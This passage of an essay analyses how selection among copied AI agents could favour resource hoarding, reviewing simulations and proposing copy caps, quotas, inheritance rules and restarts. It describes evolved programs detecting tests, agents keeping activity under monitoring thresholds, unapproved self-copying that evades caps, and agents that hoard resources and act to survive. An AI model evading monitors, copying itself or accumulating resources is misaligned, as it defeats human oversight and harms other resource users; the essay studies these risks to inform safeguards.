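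The populations have to be fairly large. If acquisitive agents start as half the population and grow 1.048 times as fast as the rest, they should make up about 76% of it after 25 cycles. But if the researchers replace every agent each cycle, chance alone typically shifts that share by about 17 percentage points in a population of 200, and by more than 40 points in a population of 20. With 200 agents and ten runs per group, the expected difference of 26 points between groups is more than three times its standard error.

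The experiment need not be expensive. For *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) spent less than $140 on about 43,000 calls to a leading model. At that rate, the whole experiment would cost roughly $650 with one call per agent per cycle. Realistic orders would cost more because they take many calls. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running their 74 published team scenarios once takes 3.4 billion tokens.

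The clearest evidence against the selection argument would be if the holdings group accumulated resources no faster than the random group, which would mean the safeguards or the rewording had removed the inherited differences. If only the earnings group matched the random group, the argument would apply only to owners who reward holdings directly, and few do. If acquisitive lineages spread but total holdings stayed flat, selection would be occurring without making the population accumulate resources. If holdings rose in the random group, that would suggest rewording was a cause.

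### Experiments with unequal copying

Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets come closest to this design because they tied copying to money and included a random control. By the last round, the largest founding lineage made up 93% of the population in the market that charged for tokens and 47% in the market that fined errors, compared with 32% in the control. The market that fined errors replaced 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the control, so faster turnover cannot explain why its largest lineage had a higher share.

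But every new agent started with 1,000 units of currency, however much its parent had, and agents could not buy or reserve anything. The researchers also tested no safeguards. Their code is public, so a natural next step would be to let agents spend their money on something they can keep.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a language model and told it to write either a selfish or a collective strategy for a game. Each user then compared results with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's choices if the peer had earned more. In games with larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

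In one of the games, players share a resource, such as a forest. If they all show restraint, they take half of the stock each round and it grows back, so over twenty rounds they collect ten times the original stock. If they all take as much as they can, they empty it in the first round and get nothing afterwards. A population can therefore become greedier and end up with less, so the decisive experiment has to measure total holdings. Willis and colleagues also explicitly asked for selfish strategies, so a goal audit should have detected them.

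In other simulations, agents use up resources when they reproduce. In Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), an agent could use 150 units of energy to create another. The prompt listed reproduction as an option but didn't tell agents to do it, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. All the agents had identical starting prompts, so these differences were probably not inherited. Selection might also have worked against the agents that saved, because they reproduced later.

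*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) includes inheritance. Agents use up food and tokens to reproduce, and their offspring get the average of both parents' attributes, with some mutation. But if agents pair at random, averaging halves the inherited variation every generation unless mutation restores it. Firms that copy whole prompts lose much less variation. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) tracks lineages of agents with different moral types, but the prompt for its most selfish type makes survival and reproduction the agent's only goal. The selection argument assumes safeguards that such an agent would not pass.

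### Programs that evolve their own copying

Simpler digital organisms allow much longer experiments. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with more than half a million programs, each made of 32 random bytes. When two programs met, the computer ran their combined code, and a program spread only if that code happened to copy it over its partner. Each program also had a mathematical task, and solving it raised the chance of an encounter from 30% to as much as 100%.

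The first programs to spread used all 32 bytes for copying and had no room to solve anything, so the number of solved tasks fell. More compact copiers later replaced them and used the spare room for the tasks. The same replacement happened more slowly in control runs that did not reward tasks. When the researchers removed the instructions that made the simplest compact copier possible, a more complicated one took over reliably only if tasks were rewarded.

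This is good evidence that selection can act on programs that have no goals, and that the rewards people set can change how programs reproduce. It does not show that selection favours programs that hold more resources, because every program had a fixed size of 32 bytes and the winning programs used less of that space for copying.

Cicala and colleagues also penalised programs for running too long during the tests. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early when a certain memory slot was not zero, which usually meant they were being tested. The organisms in Avida had also evolved to detect when they were being tested.

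### Simulated societies

In *Human Values Matter*, published in April 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when a community's values change. They put 25 language-model agents in a town with three factories. Agents needed about one unit of resources a day to survive, and they could work, give, attack or raise new agents. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove values such as benevolence, tradition and power.

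Removing benevolence from every agent quickly led to collapse, and emphasising power kept the population low. The population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, or when about three-quarters had a stronger desire for power. Emphasising tradition made agents' cash more equal, lowering the average Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3.

The researchers chose how common each value was, so the experiment shows what a mix of agents does, not how the mix arises. It is still relevant to selection, because if selection slowly made a disposition more common, the consequences might stay small for a long time and then grow quickly. However, the town was deliberately short of resources, and the exact thresholds depended on the model.

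The best-known simulated worlds of 2026 come from the company Emergence AI. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe five towns of ten agents that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. According to the developers' own report, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the results in one representative run of each town were:

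| Town | Recorded crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The crime count covers assaults, thefts and arson, but not hoarding. The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but some in the mixed town, which suggests an agent's neighbours can affect how safely it behaves. Emergence AI says it is not making causal claims about the models.

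None of this shows selection through copying, because no new agent was ever created. Agents could create one only by vote, and the mixed town approved one, named Lux, but it never appeared. Deaths can also cause selection if some models die more often than others, but ten agents are too few to show that.

### Harm that needs no selection

Teams of AI agents can do harm even if nobody copies or removes an agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. The task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

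With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, compared with about one point fewer with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three points. An assessor therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from its model, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

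In the sepsis task, most of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which agents kept to their own part of the work and left problems with the whole to others. The average gap across models was 24 points, but it shrank to four after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority over the whole system's safety.

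Paliskara and colleagues found a gap between teams and a single agent when agents shared a computing budget, and the gap also appeared in a simulated clinic. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients in time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Clearer instructions raised the teams' figure to 95.3%. When agents shared a computing budget, larger teams often did less. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

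Wealth can also become concentrated without copying. In one of Qian's markets, three agents with information of different quality bet on the same event for 40 rounds. The best-informed agent ended up with at least 99.9% of the money in at least four of five runs. This fits Blume and Easley's theory, but the agents' total wealth could not grow, because each agent's winnings came from the others. In another market, two agents with identical information finished with unequal wealth. Concentration alone is therefore poor evidence that a population is selecting for acquisitiveness.

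An assessor can separate the two kinds of harm by changing the mix of variants in the population. Harm from interaction appears in the first cycle and continues if the mix stays fixed. Harm from selection grows as the mix changes and should shrink if the assessor restores the original mix. At the procurement firm, the assessor would run this year's orders with the prompts from two years ago, in their old proportions. If the agents still hoard, selection among those prompts does not explain the hoarding.

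Both kinds can occur together. If no agent takes responsibility for the firm's total computing bill, hoarding may continue longer, which gives selection more time to spread it.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

In 2025 and 2026, some developers gave agents wallets and made their survival depend on keeping money in them. Bankless describes one such design, Conway's Automaton, which buys its own computing power, conserves money when its balance is low, and stops running when the balance reaches zero.

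According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), such an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue over some period covers its costs, including model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

The available records suggest that this is hard. An experiment called build or die gave each agent a server, a public web address, an email account, a wallet and a starting budget. Its featured agent, theking, lasted at least 26 days and 464 cycles of activity, and other agents paid for its services 49 times. At the one-cent price of its first product, those sales would have earned it 49 cents, or about a tenth of a cent per cycle, though later products may have cost more. Another agent, according to build or die's *paid-apijj*, had less than a day of funds left after six cycles and needed either income or a new deposit.

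These agents depended on people in other ways. Somebody gave theking its starting budget and told it to dominate the leaderboard. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent with plenty of money still stops if its host or account provider shuts it down. The first season of build or die is now offline.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, is a self-published story, told in an agent's voice, about the agent paying for its own computing for more than 230 hours. A story like this is weak evidence of financial independence. Evaluations of whether models can copy themselves don't measure whether richer agents in real use leave more copies.

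Self-funding agents are an example of survival that depends on resources, but they aren't good evidence of accumulation. The published cases don't include total holdings or survival rates for a whole population, and an operator is more likely to feature a success than a typical agent.

### How strong the evidence is for each premise

| Premise | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
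| 1. Successors inherit traits | Strong | Firms and researchers already copy models, prompts and code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements passed through its code |
| 2. Agents differ in inherited acquisitiveness | Moderate | Prompts and memory change many behaviours, but few studies measure holdings among agents that pass safeguards |
| 3. Acquiring more leads to more copies or funding | Weak | Simulations usually build this in, and commercial data are missing |
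| 4. Nobody offsets the advantage | Varies by deployer | Some owners have the means and a reason to intervene, while others have neither |

Another of Qian's experiments gives a reason for caution about premise 2. Twenty copies of one model repeatedly chose among 16 positions with different payoffs. In all 72 runs, the copies clustered instead of staying spread out. Agents built on the same model may therefore differ less than one would expect from their number, at least when they see the same incentives. The clusters also tended to jump between positions when the incentives crossed a threshold. A small charge for idle machines might therefore have no effect until a slight increase changed every agent's behaviour at once.

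The evidence is weaker for the conclusion than for any of the first three premises. Neither Krueger and colleagues' experiment nor Pilgrim and colleagues' showed a population of safe agents gathering more resources because the acquisitive ones left more copies.

### What deployers would have to publish

Outsiders can't measure selection from a company's total computing bill. Each quarter, they would need the same records of copies, holdings, withdrawals and ancestry that an assessor inside the firm uses, totalled by lineage and, if necessary, under code names. They would also need:

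- the rule for copying, funding and withdrawing agents, and the date of any change to it;
- the safeguards that each lineage passed;
- any money or access that people added from outside.

The dates matter because changing the rule can reverse the direction of selection. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* similarly treats models as an evolving population only over periods when deployment conditions are roughly constant.

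Leaving out withdrawn lineages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a firm runs three:

| Lineage | Copies at the start | Copies at the end | Spare machines per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 1 |
| B | 400 | 500 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 6 |

If the firm publishes figures only for A and B, the lineages it still runs, the average appears to rise from 1.44 to 1.53 spare machines per copy, and the total from 1,300 to 1,450. With C included, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.53 and the total from 1,900 to 1,450. The published figures would make it look as if selection had favoured hoarding, even though the firm withdrew its most acquisitive lineage.

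## Setting copy caps, resource quotas and rules of inheritance

The firm with lineages A, B and C withdrew its most acquisitive agents only after they had gathered 600 spare machines. It could have set limits on the whole population in advance. A *copy cap* limits how many copies run at once, a *resource quota* limits what one lineage or owner may hold, and *controlled inheritance* limits what successors may receive from their predecessors. Each restricts a different quantity, so a firm that picks the wrong one can comply with it and still accumulate resources.

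### Three limits on one population

Suppose a regulator permits 10,000 copies. At the start, 9,900 are variant A, with one spare machine each, and 100 are variant B, with three each. Without the cap, A's numbers would grow by 5% per cycle and B's by 10%, as in the earlier growth example. Whenever the total passes 10,000, operators switch off randomly chosen copies until 10,000 remain.

If a fraction k of the copies survives each removal, the ratio of B to A changes like this:

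(1.10 × k × B) / (1.05 × k × A) ≈ 1.048 × B/A

The k cancels out, so B still goes from 1% to half of the population in about 99 cycles, just as it would without a cap. The table shows the position after those 99 cycles:

| Limits in force | Total copies | Copies of B | Spare machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 5 million |
| Copy cap | 10,000 | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |
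| Copy cap and a 1% quota on B's lineage | 10,000 | 100 | 10,200 |
| Copy cap and a restart every cycle | 10,000 | 105, then 100 again | 10,210, then 10,200 |

The cap prevents the growth to 2.5 million copies in the top row, though few firms would have paid for that many anyway. The fleet's spare machines still double, and they would approach 30,000 as B displaced the rest of A.

The quota stops B at 100 copies however much it earns, which breaks the link in premise 3 between acquiring and being copied. But a quota that counts only copies still allows selection within the lineage. If one of B's 100 copies started holding six machines and had the same 1.048 advantage over the others, its descendants could make up half of the lineage after another 99 cycles. A quota that counts machines avoids this, because holding more would mean running fewer copies. With a quota of 300 machines, B could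 run 100 copies that hold three each or 50 that hold six.

In a restart, operators delete every copy and start 9,900 copies of A and 100 of B from approved files. B's share rises from 1% to 1.05% during the cycle, and the restart returns it to 1%. Operators have to restore both the files and the ratio of A to B, because B would still take over on the usual schedule if they restored only the files, and the agents would keep any habits they had learned if they restored only the ratio. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls these two kinds of change Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, and Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit learned improvements.

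Restarts are practical because software can copy itself exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a model reproducing by copying its weights can set its mutation rate to zero, after which its lineage stops evolving. Models that reproduced by teaching a successor lost much of what they knew. A firm that trains successors on an ancestor's outputs is therefore making a new model, which it would have to approve separately.

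### What counts as a copy

One of the more detailed proposals for a copy cap, in *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), concerns physical robots that reproduce by mutating or mixing their designs. Each robot might be harmless alone, but together they might use up local space, energy and raw materials. The paper proposes letting them reproduce only in central facilities, where 3D printers and automated assembly lines build the offspring. Staff could limit how many robots they build per day, test each one before releasing it, and stop all reproduction by closing the facility. They could also inspect a new design and destroy it before building the robot.

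AI software needs no factory, since anyone with the files and a suitable computer can start a copy. Eiben and colleagues also suggest controlling the supply of some ingredient that every robot needs. This second safeguard transfers better to AI systems, where the obvious ingredient to control is computing power.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, focus instead on digital minds that might have moral status, and ask which restrictions humans would accept for themselves. They argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict reproduction. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or governments might issue permits by quota. If people could duplicate themselves, each might have to share one vote with all their duplicates, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

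With AI agents, a bond could speed selection up, because the lineages that have acquired the most can most easily afford it. Money would then buy copies, as in premise 3. Free permits avoid this unless their owners can sell them. The voting rule may be the most useful of the three if a firm applies it to budgets, so that new copies have to share their parent's spending limit. Copying an agent would then not increase what its lineage could spend.

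A cap on the number of copies also creates an incentive to make each copy do more. Shulman and Bostrom point out that faster hardware can run a digital mind faster, so 10,000 copies at double speed could do roughly the work of 20,000. A single copy might also direct a hundred unregistered sub-agents. A regulator could address both problems by capping the computing power in use and counting sub-agents as copies. The number of copies would then matter mainly for tracing ancestry.

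### Whose holdings to add together

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rules for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Automated monitors would watch for warning signs, such as one group of agents monopolising computing power or an agent creating new agents unusually fast. The market could then quarantine those agents and impose strict quotas on them.

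A quota that starts only in an emergency imposes little burden while nothing is wrong. But the paper focuses on the risk of a sudden jump in what agents can do together, and selection can be much slower. After forty cycles, B would still have only about 6% of the population, which would hardly look like a monopoly. A standing quota is therefore better suited to limiting selection.

The regulator then has to decide whose holdings to add up. Suppose each owner may hold at most 1% of an industry's machines. Fifty firms could each run B up to that limit, and B would control half of the machines without any firm breaking the rule. If the limit applied to lineages instead, one owner could hold 10% by running ten acquisitive lineages at 1% each. Even with both limits, a hundred lineages with a hundred different owners could hold all the machines at 1% each, so the regulator also needs a ceiling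 on the share that all AI systems hold together.

Owners can get around a quota by dividing their agents among several identities. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses *Sybil attacks*, in which one person creates many fake identities to claim more than a fair share. One remedy is to make each claimant prove that they are a distinct human being, for example through an iris scan. That works for benefits meant for individuals, but most commercial agents belong to companies, which can register subsidiaries to claim additional quotas.

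*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes giving every agent, including those that other agents create, a permanent cryptographic identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. If a subsidiary owned the agent, a regulator would at least see the subsidiary's name. The regulator would still have to count all the companies under common control together, including any that hold machines on an agent's behalf.

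*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes giving every user the same initial amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power and other shared resources. The aim is fairness between users, but the proposal could also weaken premise 3 if the budgets stay equal. If agents could carry credits over, those that reinvested more would end up with larger budgets, like the faster-growing hospital department. If unspent credits expired every cycle and each user then received the same amount, no agent could build up an advantage this way.

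The currency would also need limits on its exchange for ordinary money, or rich owners could buy more credits. The paper suggests some human oversight of these exchanges. It also notes that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, so equal budgets wouldn't guarantee equal results.

### Selection inside a quota

Once a lineage reaches its quota, it can grow only by doing more with what it has. With a quota of 300 machines, a variant that needs half as many machines per order can fill twice as many orders, which both owners and customers should welcome.

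A quota that covers only some resources can shift accumulation to the others. If it covers machines but not supplier balances, the more efficient lineage earns more, can't spend the money on machines and leaves it in accounts with suppliers. The computing bill stays flat while the agents' control of money grows. A regulator should therefore set quotas on money, energy and access as well as computing power.

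Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out transactions to avoid triggering an automatic halt. They recommend monitoring measures that change over time and that the agents can't see. I think changing the measures matters more than hiding them. If a firm keeps copying whichever agents escape intervention, it can breed agents that stay under a hidden threshold even if none of them knows it exists, much as Ofria's digital organisms came to pass his tests. A legal limit on owners also can't be completely secret, because owners need to know what to obey. A regulator could publish the quota but vary the dates and methods of its inspections.

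### What successors may receive

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to control inheritance as well as copying. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, proposes treating model variants as genetic material. In practice, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, people would review adapters and merged models and record where they came from. People would also have to approve each deployment and any attempt by a system to host itself.

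Rana and Singh would add signed and revocable variants. A digital signature shows who approved a version and that nobody has altered it since. If a reviewer later finds that a script opens accounts and never closes them, the firm can cancel its approval, and the script will no longer run on any machine that checks signatures. This is much quicker than searching 10,000 agents for the script, but only if every machine checks signatures.

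At the procurement firm, a rule of inheritance might sort items into three groups:

- Successors receive the audited model and the approved prompts and scripts automatically.
- They receive new notes, scripts and adapters only after a review.
- They never receive balances, open accounts, machine reservations or a raised spending limit.

The last group is the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to judge what a piece of text might lead an agent to do. It also stops a lineage from passing on a resource advantage, even if reviewers miss the habit that produced it.

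If 10,000 agents each write one note a week and a review takes five minutes, the firm would need more than 20 full-time reviewers to check every note. But Karten and colleagues' game-playing agents never used most of what they saved. The firm could let notes expire by default and review only the 200 that agents use most, which would take about 17 hours a week.

Restarts also discard useful learning along with bad habits. If agents became 1% more productive each week from experience, they would be 68% more productive after a year, but weekly restarts would erase each week's gain. The firm could instead restart every 13 weeks, after reviewing what the agents had learned and adding the best of it to the approved version. B's share would then drift from 1% to about 1.8% before each restart. The firm would have to return to the original mix each time, because approving whatever mix it found would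 let the drift continue.

As with frozen prompts, the firm has to choose a restrained version to restart from, and it should audit that version more thoroughly than any other. Eiben and colleagues make the related point that evolution can change safe values built into robots, so someone has to verify that each newly built robot still has them.

### Does control have to be complete?

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, says human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". This is because imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

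The 10,000-copy case shows how a cap could do this. Suppose one unregistered copy starts a lineage that grows by 10% per cycle. If the cap holds registered copies at 10,000, the unregistered lineage matches them in about 97 cycles. Without a cap, registered copies would keep growing by 5% per cycle, and the unregistered lineage would need about 198 cycles to catch up, roughly twice as long.

However, inspectors don't have to find every unregistered copy. If a lineage grows by 10% per cycle and inspectors then remove 10% of the copies, it shrinks, since 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. But some variants may be harder to find, and if inspectors caught only 5% of one, it would grow by 4.5% per cycle. So incomplete control can work as long as detection keeps improving. That seems achievable for a firm whose managers make all the copies, and much less so for systems that can spread across the internet by themselves.

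This is the best argument for a red line on unapproved self-copying. Rana and Singh would allow release only if agents are prohibited from obtaining cloud computing by themselves and from deploying themselves without supervision. Boudry also treats control over reproduction as decisive in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). A red line would not have stopped the hoarding at the procurement firm, where no agent copied itself. But without one, agents could get around any cap or quota by starting copies that nobody counts.

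People can also undermine the controls. Eiben and colleagues warn that robots might evolve features that humans find lovable, such as big eyes, and that their controllers might then give them extra energy or refuse to switch them off. Robots might also escape monitoring by no longer sharing data about their operation. Eiben and colleagues consider this more realistic than robots reproducing outside the central facilities, and suggest fitting every robot with a mandatory recorder like an aircraft's black box. For software agents, the cloud provider could keep an equivalent record that the agents couldn't edit.

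### What current rules require

Current AI laws mostly deal with disclosure, liability and specific harms. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sexual images published without consent. Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance* describes the rules for AI agents in the United States as a patchwork of state laws. New York's RAISE Act is a transparency law for frontier AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation*. California's AB 316 prevents developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That gives deployers a reason to restrain agents that do identifiable damage, but few people could show in court that another firm's idle machines had harmed them.

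The EU's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report certain incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that this duty depends on an uncertain definition, and that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of shared software. Slow accumulation may never produce a single event that a company would recognise as an incident.

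A bill in the US Congress comes closer to limiting AI populations. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to maintain a process for slowing or suspending covered systems, according to MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). Such a process would help operators carry out a coordinated shutdown, but it wouldn't limit how many copies run before anyone uses it.

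Neither these measures nor the reported provisions of Microsoft's draft code cap the number of copies or their combined holdings. For now, an assessor will mostly find such limits, if any exist, in a firm's own budgets and contracts.

### What a quota costs

Suppose each copy of A earns $100 per cycle after machine costs, and each copy of B earns $110. After 99 cycles under the cap alone, about 5,000 copies are Bs. A 1% quota would keep 4,900 of those places for A, so owners would lose 4,900 × $10 = $49,000 per cycle, or nearly 5% of their income. The quota would also prevent the fleet from holding 9,800 more spare machines.

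The owners therefore give up $5 for each idle machine avoided. The quota is worth having if an idle machine costs other buyers more than that, perhaps through higher computing prices, but not if it costs them less. An assessor could roughly estimate this cost from how much prices rise when agents reserve more machines.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes charging agents for the costs they impose on others, including the use of disproportionate amounts of computing power. In this example, a charge of more than $5 per spare machine would make B less profitable than A without anyone having to count lineages. It would also let an owner keep idle machines that were worth the charge. But the regulator would have to know roughly how large B's advantage was and keep the charge above it, whereas the quota would hold B at 100 copies however large that advantage became.

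A firm that adopts limits when its competitors don't may lose business. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem with safety checks, which can make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, although they admit that the risks are hard to estimate in advance. Certificates for holding few resources would also need buyers who care about idle machines, and a procurement firm's customers have little reason to care.

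Firms could also get around one country's cap on copies by running the extra copies abroad and selling their services back. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for common international standards to prevent such safe havens. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of outlawing transactions with unregistered agents. A country could then enforce its limits on foreign agents by restricting trade with them, as long as buyers could check the register. But the paper notes that no single participant can determine how separate the agent economy is from the human one, so a barrier like this requires broad cooperation.

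### The power of the enforcer

Enforcing limits on software requires inspecting what computers run. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that unregulated evolution could override the values of governments and voters in favour of whatever reproduces fastest in the short run. They also propose that society will need to govern any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned computers, because what happens inside it will matter so much morally and practically. To protect privacy, they imagine an AI inspector with publicly readable source code that has full access to a computer, reports only whether it found a crime and then discards its memories.

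This could prevent leaks, but whoever defines the crimes would still have enormous power. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. The economist Robin Hanson objects more fundamentally, in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* on Overcoming Bias, that strict control of digital minds looks a lot like slavery. He also seems to doubt that governments could manage strong limits on reproduction. The comparison with slavery has force only if the systems have interests of their own, a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom also take seriously. His doubt about governments applies even to procurement agents.

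A copy cap or quota needs much less surveillance than Bostrom and Shulman envision. An enforcer could count machines, copies and balances from cloud bills and bank records, without reading what any agent writes. Controlled inheritance requires someone to read prompts and notes, so it makes sense for the firm to do that itself and for outsiders to check only the signatures. Separating the body that counts from the body that sets the limits would also make capture harder.

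Lobbying could defeat the limits even if no regulator is captured. The firms closest to a quota have the most to gain from raising it, and probably the most money to spend on lobbying. Even a 5% increase each year would double the quota in about 14 years. Increases could expire automatically unless the regulator renewed them, which would at least force firms to make their case again.

### An order of adoption

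It makes sense to start with measures that impose little burden and that later measures depend on. Lineage records come first because nobody can enforce a quota on a lineage without knowing which copies belong to it. Copy caps come late because they limit both restrained and acquisitive agents.

| Step | Measure | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lineage records, and identifiers linked to legal owners | Cloud bills show more computing than the registered copies use |
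| 2 | A ban on unapproved self-copying and on agents obtaining their own computing | Inspectors find running copies that nobody approved |
| 3 | No inheritance of balances, accounts, reservations or raised limits | New copies hold more on their first day than the founding agent did |
| 4 | Quotas by lineage and by owner, with a ceiling on the total | Many owners sit just below the limit, new subsidiaries appear, or holdings of uncounted resources rise |
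| 5 | A copy cap, set above current needs | Computing power per copy rises while the number of copies stays level |
| 6 | Regular restarts, for lineages that keep drifting | The mix at the end of a cycle has moved further than one cycle of growth can explain |

A single firm can take the first three steps this month. It can also set quotas for its own lineages, but the quotas by owner and the ceiling on the total require a law or agreement among firms. Restarts come last because they sacrifice the most learning, though a firm with a frozen model and no saved memory could adopt them earlier and lose almost nothing.

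Firms should decide in advance which measurements will trigger action. In the 10,000-copy case, an enforced quota would keep B at 100 copies, while an unenforced one would let B reach about 158 after ten cycles, long before the fleet's total holdings had noticeably changed. The regulator should publish the share of computing power, money, energy and access that all AI systems control, along with every exemption it has granted. If that share rises while every firm reports full compliance, the most likely explanations are exemptions, relocation abroad or a resource that the quotas don't cover.
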